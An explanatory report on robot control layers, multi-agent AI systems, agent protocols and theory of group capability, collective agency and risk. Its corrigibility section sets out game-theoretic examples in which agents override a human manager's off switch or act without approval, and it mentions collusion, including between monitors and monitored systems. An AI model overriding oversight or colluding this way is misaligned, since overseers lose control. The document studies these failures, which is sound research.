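# Advances in robotics and the joining of AI systems into coordinated groups

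## Robots, agents and the ways they are joined

A multi-agent system is a set of AI systems whose actions affect one another. Its members can be programs that browse the web and write code, or robots that carry boxes through a warehouse, and similar AI models now run both. Engineers join these systems in the hope that the group can do work that no single member can. But even if a developer finds every member safe on its own, they may still not know how the group will behave.

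Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls a system an agent only if it runs a loop. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. A chatbot that answers once and stops is therefore not an agent. Each running copy of an agent counts as a separate agent because it has its own record of what has happened so far. Words like "plan" and "reason" describe output here, so an agent "plans" when it produces something that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

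### How a robot is controlled in layers

A robot can run the same loop with a body instead of a browser, but controlling a body requires speed. *Helix*, the 2025 announcement of a control model by the humanoid-robot maker Figure, explains that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while the networks that move a robot's joints are fast but narrow. The common remedy is to stack several controllers that run at different speeds.

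Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot controlled by three models that run at different speeds. If the robot's job is to empty a dishwasher, the slow planning model interprets the scene and the request and chooses the next sub-goal, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. It passes that goal as a string of numbers to a faster movement model, which combines them with camera images, touch readings and joint positions to work out where every joint should go next. The fastest model, a small network trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and in simulation, turns those targets into motor commands and keeps the robot upright.

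Humanoid, a London company, puts a further layer on top, according to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026). This fleet orchestrator assigns tasks to many robots and treats each robot as a tool. The update rates of the two designs give a sense of the range:

| Layer | What it produces | Helix (Figure) | KinetIQ (Humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet orchestrator | Tasks for each robot | No such layer described | Reacts within seconds |
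| Planner | The next sub-goal | About 7–9 times a second | From a second to under a minute |
| Movement model | Target positions for the body | 200 times a second | 5–10 predictions a second, each a chunk of actions at 30–50 a second |
| Balance controller | Joint-level commands | 1,000 times a second | 50 times a second |

The planning rate for Helix is for the 2025 version and comes from a model catalogue, Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. For Helix 02, Figure wrote only that the planner works slowly. The two values in the bottom row differ by a factor of twenty, probably in part because the two companies place the boundary between layers differently.

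In KinetIQ, the movement model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Figure uses the same term for Helix as a whole. KinetIQ's VLA computes its next chunk of movements while the robot is still executing the last one. To stop the two from clashing, it takes as input the part of the old chunk that the robot will carry out in the meantime. Each skill also reports "success", "failure" or "in progress" up to the planner, which can ask a person for help through the fleet layer.

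Google DeepMind uses a separate model for planning. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that an embodied reasoning model works out the steps, talks to people and tracks progress, while a VLA handles the movements. This division matters when robots work in groups because orders from other machines usually enter near the top of the stack. A balance controller will keep a robot steady whether or not the order is mistaken.

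### Four ways of joining

Two AI systems can be linked without exchanging a message. The least visible link is shared weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine a model's output. A maker can copy them into any number of machines. If two household robots run the same weights and one mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, the other probably will too. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can repeat identically across a whole population of agents, which has no real parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. This is usually called correlated failure, in which many systems make the same error at once because they share a model, software or information.

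Pooled training data works more slowly. Suppose robot vacuum cleaners in ten thousand homes send their maker recordings of the cables that trapped them, and the maker trains the next version on them all. After the update, even a machine that has never encountered a cable avoids them. Faulty behavior can spread in the same way. What a model learns on one type of robot can also carry over to another. Parada reports that a Google DeepMind model built for many kinds of robot adapts to a new two-armed machine within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. KinetIQ users can save a plan that one robot worked out and share it across the fleet without any retraining.

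Messages are the form of joining that most people picture. They can pass directly between equals, as when a phone's assistant hands a long-running job to the agent inside an app. They can also pass through an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to others, which are then its subagents. Some commercial coding assistants already do this when they start several workers on parts of one programming job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, sort groups into four layouts according to who communicates with whom:

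- independent: the agents work apart, and the system merges their outputs;
- centralised: everything goes through an orchestrator;
- decentralised: the agents exchange messages as peers;
- hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents also talk among themselves.

Finally, agents can affect each other through a shared environment, even if neither knows that the other exists. For example, two colleagues may each have an assistant that edits the team calendar, and one assistant may move a meeting that the other has just planned a trip around. Coding agents can interfere with each other in the same way in a code repository, as can robots in a kitchen when one moves a pan that another was about to pick up. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in 2026 and found that firms rarely built groups of connected agents on purpose. The exceptions were agents that interacted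 through shared documents, calendars and code, and coding assistants with subagents.

The notation of Kim and colleagues shows why some of these links are easy to miss. They write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is their shared environment, C is the communication topology and Ω is the orchestration policy. Messages fall under C and Ω, and shared surroundings under E. Shared weights and pooled data have no symbol of their own and appear only as similarities between the agents' reasoning models, so even a complete diagram of a system's communication would omit them.

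### MCP and A2A

Messages need a common format, and two open standards now supply much of it. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects a model to tools and data. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that without tools, a model can only suggest steps, and the user "become[s] its hands", opening the calendar and sending the email. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that models could carry out such steps themselves. The protocol specifies how providers describe their tools, how models pass inputs to them and how the results come back. In July 2026, the maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. They also released a version in which every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can respond.

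Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop to show when each protocol applies. The customer describes a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent over A2A. A mechanic agent reads the fault codes from a scanner over MCP, then asks a supplier's agent for a part over A2A.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". Messages carry text, files or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. By design, the agent that hands over the work never sees the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Competitors can therefore cooperate without exposing their systems, but neither side can inspect the other. Version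 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards. A signature can establish who published a card, but not how the agent will act.

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims more than 150 supporting organisations for A2A, though that number is a poor guide to how many agents exchange work. It also lists live uses, including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which passes jobs to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol. Both accounts may be accurate, since the foundation promotes the standard and picks its examples, while the Australian consultations covered a limited set of firms.

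### Why the comparison needs equal computation

A claim that a group can do more than one system must specify how much computation the single system was allowed. Aggregated capability means what a group of AI systems can do together, measured against its best single member given the same total computation. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the term "budgeted synergy" for a group that outperforms that member. They contrast scaling up, which gives all the computation to one agent, with scaling out, which divides it among many.

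In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In the same account, it reported that the number of tokens used (the word fragments a model reads and writes, a rough measure of computation) explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. According to Anthropic's usage figures, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. On those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The 90.2% improvement may therefore come from teamwork or mostly from the extra tokens, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

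Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, ran the stricter version on questions that require several linked facts. A single agent received the whole budget of B thinking tokens. In their main group design, a planner split the question into k steps, and each step received B/k. Even this comparison was hard to keep fair, because Google's Gemini 2.5 models produced far less visible thinking than the budget allowed when called once, while a group that made several calls produced more under the same nominal limit. A fair test therefore has to check how many tokens each side used as well as how many it was allowed.

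Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages a group makes from C. The messages cannot hold more information about the answer than C does, so I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is the information that two things share. The best possible guess from C is therefore at least as good as the best from M. The argument depends on the single agent making full use of C, and real models lose track of long or cluttered material. It also assumes that one agent can have all of C, which is false when the information is split between different companies or between robots in different rooms.

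The measure does not count speed, although a group working in parallel may finish sooner with the same computation. It also leaves out the physical help that another robot provides. A second robot can lift the other end of a sofa, which extra computation would not let the first robot do. Parada writes that cooperating robots can complete work that one robot could not do alone. That gain may come from the extra arms, the coordination or both, and only a test that controls for bodies as well as computation could show which.

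### What each kind of evidence can show

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that gives exact conditions under which groups of agents help or fail. They check the boundaries in simulations built on the theorem's own assumptions, which confirm the mathematics but leave open how often real agents meet the conditions.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computation, varying only the model and how the agents were coordinated. A difference in performance between two configurations of the same model can therefore fairly be attributed to the coordination. It is less certain how well the results apply to other work. Their statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance across six sets of test tasks, and work in an office or a factory differs from all six.

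A demonstration can leave out failed attempts and human help. Figure's four-minute video of Helix 02 emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions shows that a robot did this at least once, if one accepts the company's word that nobody intervened. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that performance in a different kitchen was unknown. A benchmark repeats a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes, so it provides a success rate, but only for those tasks.

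Unlike any of these, incidents happen outside a planned test, so nobody can dismiss them as products of an artificial set-up. They are weak evidence of how often such events occur, because unnoticed incidents go unreported, and of what causes them, because nobody ran the same events with one factor changed. The account also often comes from a company with an interest in how the incident is presented.

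Security research provides evidence that falls between an experiment and a real incident. A researcher who takes over a robot proves that the flaw exists and that someone with the same access could exploit it, but not that anyone has. Scenario and policy analysis extends furthest into the future and is based on the least observation. Even if each step in a five-step scenario is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a one-in-three chance of happening.

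## Theory: what a group can do that its members cannot

Three short formulas account for much of what a group of agents can gain or lose compared with a single agent. They come from elementary probability, so they apply to people as well as to robots and software.

### Repeated attempts, long chains and shared errors

Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in 20% of its attempts. If n agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, that gives 0.89.

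The formula holds only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Automatic tests may be enough for a bug fix, but reliably checking a legal opinion may cost as much as the opinion itself. Even a fairly good check limits the gain. If it passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, the first answer to pass will be right only about 71% of the time, however many agents try.

The attempts must also be independent. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the agents have a one-in-five chance with every bug, or that they always fix the same fifth of bugs and never the rest, in which case ten attempts achieve no more than one. Even when both conditions hold, a success rate of 0.89 does not demonstrate aggregated capability, because a single agent with the same total computation could make the ten attempts one after another. To outperform its best member, a group needs members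 that differ in what they can do, know or reach.

Dividing a long task among a group can make it less likely to succeed. Suppose a task has k steps, each depending on the one before. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability p^k. Twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A single agent doing all twenty steps has the same problem, but a group adds handovers, and each handover is another step that can fail.

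A group can add checking. If a reliable checker catches each failed step and allows one more attempt, the success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, and that of the whole chain from 0.36 to 0.95. On average, this takes about 5% more attempts, plus the checks themselves. Running the whole chain twice and checking only the final results would succeed 59% of the time. The placement of checks can therefore matter more than the number of agents.

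The third formula covers shared errors. If ten robots estimate the weight of the same crate and the operator averages their estimates, independent errors partly cancel out. But if the errors of any two robots have correlation r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 1, the average is no better than a single estimate. At r = 0.3, ten estimates are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding more robots can never raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

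This formula assumes equally accurate members, the same correlation between every pair and a plain average, so it is only a rough guide for votes or written answers. It does show why variety helps. If one of the ten robots made errors unrelated to those of the other nine, the group would count as 3.2 independent members, more than the 3.0 for twenty robots that all shared the correlation of 0.3. Shared weights and shared information both tend to raise r, so a group of copies gains less from growing.

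### Collective superintelligence and patchwork AGI

The idea that many limited minds could form a far more capable one predates current AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and scientific communities are weaker versions of such a system. Bostrom expected it to do best on problems that split into parts which its members can solve in parallel and verify separately. The arithmetic supports this, since repeated attempts and long chains both depend heavily on reliable checks.

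Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model of "comprehensive AI services", separate systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and people or programs combine them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites him as a forerunner because he thought superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from coordinated services than from a single agent.

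Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent on its own. Agents could pass each task to whichever member does it best, split up tasks that no member can do alone, or buy missing skills from one another. Companies work in a similar way, as do markets in which no participant oversees the whole.

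Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and A writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis, although no member can.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the members differ mainly in their tools. B has a search tool, C a document parser and D a way to run code. If A had all three, which a standard such as MCP is meant to make possible, it might write the report alone. A more convincing example would have differences that are harder to remove, perhaps because each member's owner keeps its data private.

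Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, formalize the pooling of skills. Each task has a list of required capabilities and the number of agents that must have each one. The financial report might need one searcher, one parser and one coder. A set of network nodes is a "capability-covering coalition" if it includes the node where the task arose and its agents together meet every number on the list. They also require a budget that covers the work and the communication, and a way to divide the reward so that no member loses by taking part. They define the "feasibility radius" as the smallest number of network links within which the initiating node can find a suitable coalition.

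This definition treats capabilities as all or nothing. A coalition can have every capability a task requires and still often fail at it. If three members each succeed at their step 80% of the time, they complete a three-step chain only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

### Protocols and the signs of emergence

Agents can combine their skills only if they can find and call on them, so Tomašev and colleagues give communication protocols a central role. They suggest that the spread of standards such as MCP and A2A may drive general capability as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The timing of any emergence would then depend on economics as well as research. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network stays sparse and emergence comes later, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone builds safety measures for it.

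Tomašev and colleagues also consider a sudden transition. The necessary skills might already exist across a network but not be combined because no agent assigns tasks well enough. A better orchestrator could then make the whole network more capable without changing its members. The researchers would also count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired human experts for narrow jobs or physical work.

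Nobody could detect such a system by testing one model. The basic sign that they propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, over a range of fields wide enough to count as general. To watch for this, they suggest that observers could:

- track the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions complete;
- measure how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of capability;
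- look for stable, heavily used clusters in the map of which agents communicate, which they call "intelligence cores".

They accept that emergence may have no clear starting point, in which case observers would have to follow trends instead of waiting for a threshold.

These signs would be hard to measure. To show that no member could do a task alone, someone would have to give each member the same tools and computation and let it try. Mapping communication would require records from many companies, and a busy cluster might just be a popular payment service. The hypothesis is testable in principle, but no one currently appears able to test it on a large open network.

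### Would one strong model make the network unnecessary?

A model that is good at everything would leave the other agents with little to contribute. In Yang and Zhu's notation, if a task needs each capability once, a single agent that has them all can form a coalition of one. That agent would also avoid coordination overhead and keep all the information in one place, which gives it the theoretical advantage that Tran and Kiela described.

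Single agents have improved quickly since Tomašev and colleagues proposed the hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that most models could not handle software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three hours. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tracks this measure, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate. Handling long software tasks is only one of many abilities, but it is one that a network was supposed to supply because single agents lacked it.

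Their main answer is that the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the strongest model became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single entity. The argument gives a good reason to expect many agents, but less reason to expect a network that can do what the best single model cannot, because a firm that sends its invoices to a cheap model saves money without extending what AI can do.

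The case for networks is stronger when a task is limited by access, location or time rather than intelligence. Improving a single model will not give it access to a hospital's private records or let one robot lift boxes in two cities at once, and a faster model only partly helps with a tight deadline. A network that overcomes these limits could become very capable without getting any better at hard reasoning.

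### Are copies of one model a group or one system?

Many of the agents in such a network might run the same model. When it comes to errors, a thousand copies are close to being one system run in parallel. If they share the same blind spots, r is near 1 and a vote among them adds little. But copies that read different documents or control different robots can still do separate work.

Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage. Agents that are instances of one model may have less conflict among themselves than people in an organisation, and one coordinator can in principle talk to every copy directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. But copies with the same goal do not necessarily act as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both want to maximise the same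 total reward, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

A single agent in control of both choices would pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 even though their interests don't conflict. Each is already making its best response to the other, because if either switches alone, the reward falls from 1 to 0. If instead each agent chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1, and the pair behaves like a single agent. Whether copies amount to one system therefore depends on how they take each other's choices into account, as well as on their goals. Copies of a model may well do this better than unrelated agents, but sharing a model does not guarantee it.

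### When a group counts as an agent

A group could have capabilities that its members lack, and it might also pursue a goal that none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when assuming that it acts rationally towards a goal correctly predicts what it does. The members need not share an intention or know that they belong to a group.

To make this precise, they compare two causal models. The detailed one has a separate decision for each member, while the simple one has a single decision-maker in place of several. Someone then changes the detailed model, for instance by altering the reward for one action, and works out how the members respond. They make the matching change in the simple model and work out how its one agent responds. If the results match for every change that the translation between the models covers, the simple model is a valid abstraction.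 In symbols,

P(τ(V)) in M after change y = P(V*) in M* after change ω(y).

The detailed model M has variables V, the simple model M* has variables V*, τ translates outcomes, and ω translates changes. If the decision-maker in M* also responds rationally to some goal, the group is an agent with that goal.

This definition is so broad that it includes a stone, which perfectly pursues any goal that all outcomes satisfy equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior changes when its circumstances do. They prove that, under a technical condition on the translation, members with fixed policies cannot form a non-trivial collective agent. A policy is a rule that turns inputs into actions. Even a policy that reacts to inputs is fixed if the rule would have been the same in surroundings that worked differently. Training adapts policies to their surroundings,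 so the proof probably rules out few groups of trained systems.

Their main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An actor-critic system has two parts. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action as accurately as possible, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal. Yet if the critic predicts well, the pair acts exactly as a single reward-maximising agent would, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction. This matters for safety because the combined system has a reason to manipulate the state of the world, but a standard test for incentives finds no such reason when applied to each part separately.

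They also tested how well the idea works as an approximation. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. A model that treated each country as one agent then predicted how pollution would change when the citizens' preferences changed. The baseline prediction was that pollution would not change.

| How citizens' preferences were combined | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
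|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (payments encourage honest reporting, and the country maximises total benefit) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first row mostly confirms that the method works, because adding up the citizens' preferences in this simulation produces a country with preferences of the same form. The median vote is more informative because it made the country look nearly like an agent, which was not guaranteed. With a random dictator, the country did not look like an agent. Whether the same citizens formed something like an agent therefore depended on how the system combined their choices. This suggests that in groups of AI agents, the orchestrator's rules deserve as much scrutiny as the members, though Jørgensen and colleagues have so far only discussed how to apply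 their method to language-model agents. The method also describes only settled behavior, not how agents change while they are still learning about each other.

A group can have collective agency without much collective intelligence, and vice versa. Three simple programs might together pursue a clear goal but do it badly, while a patchwork of agents, like a city's whole workforce, might be able to do almost any job yet have no goal of its own. Drexler proposed his AI services partly as a safer alternative to one superintelligent agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this safety depends on preventing unwanted collective agents from forming among the services.

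### Three ways for a group to fail

A group of individually acceptable agents could also do harm without forming a new collective goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether they are meant to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two robots from one warehouse might each wait for the other at a doorway. In a conflict, the agents' goals differ, as when robots from two tenants block each other at the only lift. Collusion is cooperation in a setting that relies on competition. Pricing agents at two rival shops might both learn to keep prices high, even though neither owner asked them to.

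Collusion makes it hard to treat cooperativeness as a safety property. A developer who trains agents to get along may reduce the first two kinds of failure but make the third more likely. Some safety schemes use one AI system to monitor another, and they work only if the monitor does not cooperate with the system it is supposed to report.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

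| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Two purchasing agents hide their owners' price limits and miss a deal that would suit both |
| Network effects | A small change in members or connections changes the whole group's behavior | One agent enters a wrong address in a file that a hundred others read |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behavior | Customers keep the sales agents that sell most, including some that mislead |
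| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in a feedback loop | Two sellers' agents each price a book just above the other's, and the price climbs without limit |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments as threats | Robots from rival firms meet in an aisle, and neither gives way because neither can count on a returned favour |
| Emergent agency | New goals or capabilities arise from harmless parts | A predictor and a chooser together seek a reward that neither seeks alone |
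| Multi-agent security | Groups create new weaknesses and new kinds of attack | An attacker splits a forbidden job into harmless-looking requests to several agents |

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. Several of the factors would not show up in safety tests of individual agents. Two agents that loyally serve different owners can come into conflict because the owners' interests differ. An error rate that is tolerable in one agent can be too high in a network where agents build on each other's output, which is the same problem as with chained steps.

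A taxonomy organises possibilities without measuring them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which presented the taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the foundation has since described several incidents and claimed that none of this was unanticipated. That is fair, but categories this broad would fit almost any incident involving more than one agent, so the fit is weak evidence of which failures are likely.

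### Agents that accept correction, in a group that does not

Agents are corrigible if they let people correct them or switch them off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible. Their proof extends a model of one agent and one human that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

In the original game, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only a "belief" about it, in the sense of a range of possible values with a probability for each. Waiting has an advantage for the agent because the human will tend to block a harmful action. It also has a cost, since the human sometimes makes mistakes and blocks a good action or allows a bad one. The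 model gives the chance of approval as

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.

An agent is corrigible in this model if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent whose belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent gains more by asking when it is less certain (larger σ) or the human is more reliable (smaller β). With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

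This guarantee is easily broken even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what a human wants as the two work together. An optimal agent in this model can stop being corrigible after minor changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, the human is rational and feedback is free.

The group version adds a second agent with its own action. The two agents choose at the same time and receive the same real payoff, though they may disagree about what it will be. Agrawal and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. They call the group corrigible if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait. An agent is individually corrigible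 if it would wait when the other is off.

In the worked example, a firm has two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one, and a single manager oversees both. To act means to launch the campaign and override the manager's off switch. If both campaigns run, they split a budget 40 to 60, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = β = 1. Because 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent on its own would wait. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

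| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.39. Launching its campaign would raise that to 0.41, so it acts. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 if it keeps waiting and 0.10 if it acts, so it acts too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, because that would lower its expected payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents acting is the only equilibrium, although each expects less from it than from both waiting.

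This is because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching removes that option. Neither agent wants to escape oversight for its own sake, and both want the firm to do well.

Agrawal and colleagues then identify when this can happen. If the joint value is u₁ + u₂, corrigibility carries over to the group. Suppose agent 2 acts. Agent 1 then adds the same estimate of u₂ to the values of acting, waiting and switching off, so the term cancels and agent 1 makes the same choice it would make alone. This holds for any number of agents.

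When the values combine in other ways, agent 1's decision depends on how much it adds when agent 2 acts. If f is the joint value, this contribution is z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂, and agent 1 waits only if z passes the single-agent test. In the advertising example, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Under agent 1's beliefs, z has a mean of 0.384 and, if the two values are independent, a variance of 0.32. The mean is well above the limit of 0.32/2 = 0.16, so agent 1 does not wait. Sharing the budget has reduced its uncertainty much more than its expected gain, and the manager's advice is no longer worth the risk of a mistake. Small departures from addition can also stop an agent from waiting. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with μ = 0.4 has an effective mean of 0.55 and will not wait when the other acts.

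This result depends on the human making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the campaigns were worth and whatever the agents believed. Better-informed and less hurried overseers would therefore help, as would better agents. The example also depends on each agent keeping its own view despite knowing that the other holds the opposite one. Two agents that learned from each other's estimates might move closer to agreement and wait.

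In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which fear of the other side can lead to a worse outcome for both. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyber threats. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too (3 against 2). The example is an illustration and falls outside their formal model because the two countries have different interests. It may be the easier case to fix, since a trusted promise to wait would be enough to keep both systems at the better outcome.

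There is little earlier work on the question. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied two-player games in which agents can always ask a human for supervision. For a game between a defender and an adversary, they worked out what the defender must believe about the game and the human's rationality to remain corrigible.

Agrawal and colleagues prove by counterexample that corrigible agents do not always form a corrigible group, for agents of the kind in their model. How common the problem is remains open. They write that it is the norm across many ways of combining values, but they leave the supporting plots to a later version. Their definition also counts it as a failure when an agent would rather switch itself off than wait, which is much less worrying than overriding a human. Real language-model agents do not compute equilibria,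 often act in turn and can talk to each other, and these differences could make the problem better or worse.

Based on this analysis, designers can aim for tasks whose joint value is close to the sum of their separate values. If the firm gave each campaign its own full budget and neither campaign took customers from the other, the joint value would be u₁ + u₂, and both agents would wait for the manager.

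## Benchmarks and demonstrations of single robots

The abilities of a single robot are the baseline for judging what a team adds. By the end of 2026, a humanoid could make beds and fold towels in homes it had never entered, though it failed nearly half the time in its maker's own tests. General language models with no specially trained movement model could walk a simulated humanoid across a room and play a tune on a toy piano, but could not load a washing machine.

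### How developers train a VLA

A VLA usually starts as a model that links images to words, which it learned from pictures and text on the web. It can therefore already recognise a dishwasher and connect it with an instruction to put the plates away. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people steering the robots remotely. Each recording pairs the camera images and joint readings at time t (oₜ) and the instruction (ℓ) with the movements that followed (a). In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

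L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, ℓ),

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded movements and h sets how far ahead it predicts. The loss falls as the model's predictions come closer to what the robot in the recording did.

When a robot learns by imitating recordings, a small error can leave it in a position that no recording covers, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Recordings of slips and recoveries help, as long as the model can tell them apart from good examples. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, addresses this by labeling the recordings for its π0.7 model with their quality and speed, so it can use failed and slow attempts that it would otherwise have to discard.

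Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) made the term VLA common. It represented robot movements as if they were words, which let one network learn from both web data and robot data. That year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings of 22 kinds of robot from many laboratories. Their successors keep both ideas but often generate movements in a separate part of the network. In π0.7, a language model with 4 billion parameters works with an "action expert" of 860 million. *HuGe* (2026) describes a rival family called world-action models, which build on video-prediction models and use the predicted images to help choose movements.

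Robot recordings are expensive because each hour of data takes an hour of a machine's time and usually an hour of a person's. Some companies collect more of them anyway. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a VLA based on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. Others collect videos of people. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people send in videos of their daily activities. The company claims 44,000 active contributors a week and 30 minutes of uploaded video every second, which would come to about 43,000 hours a day.

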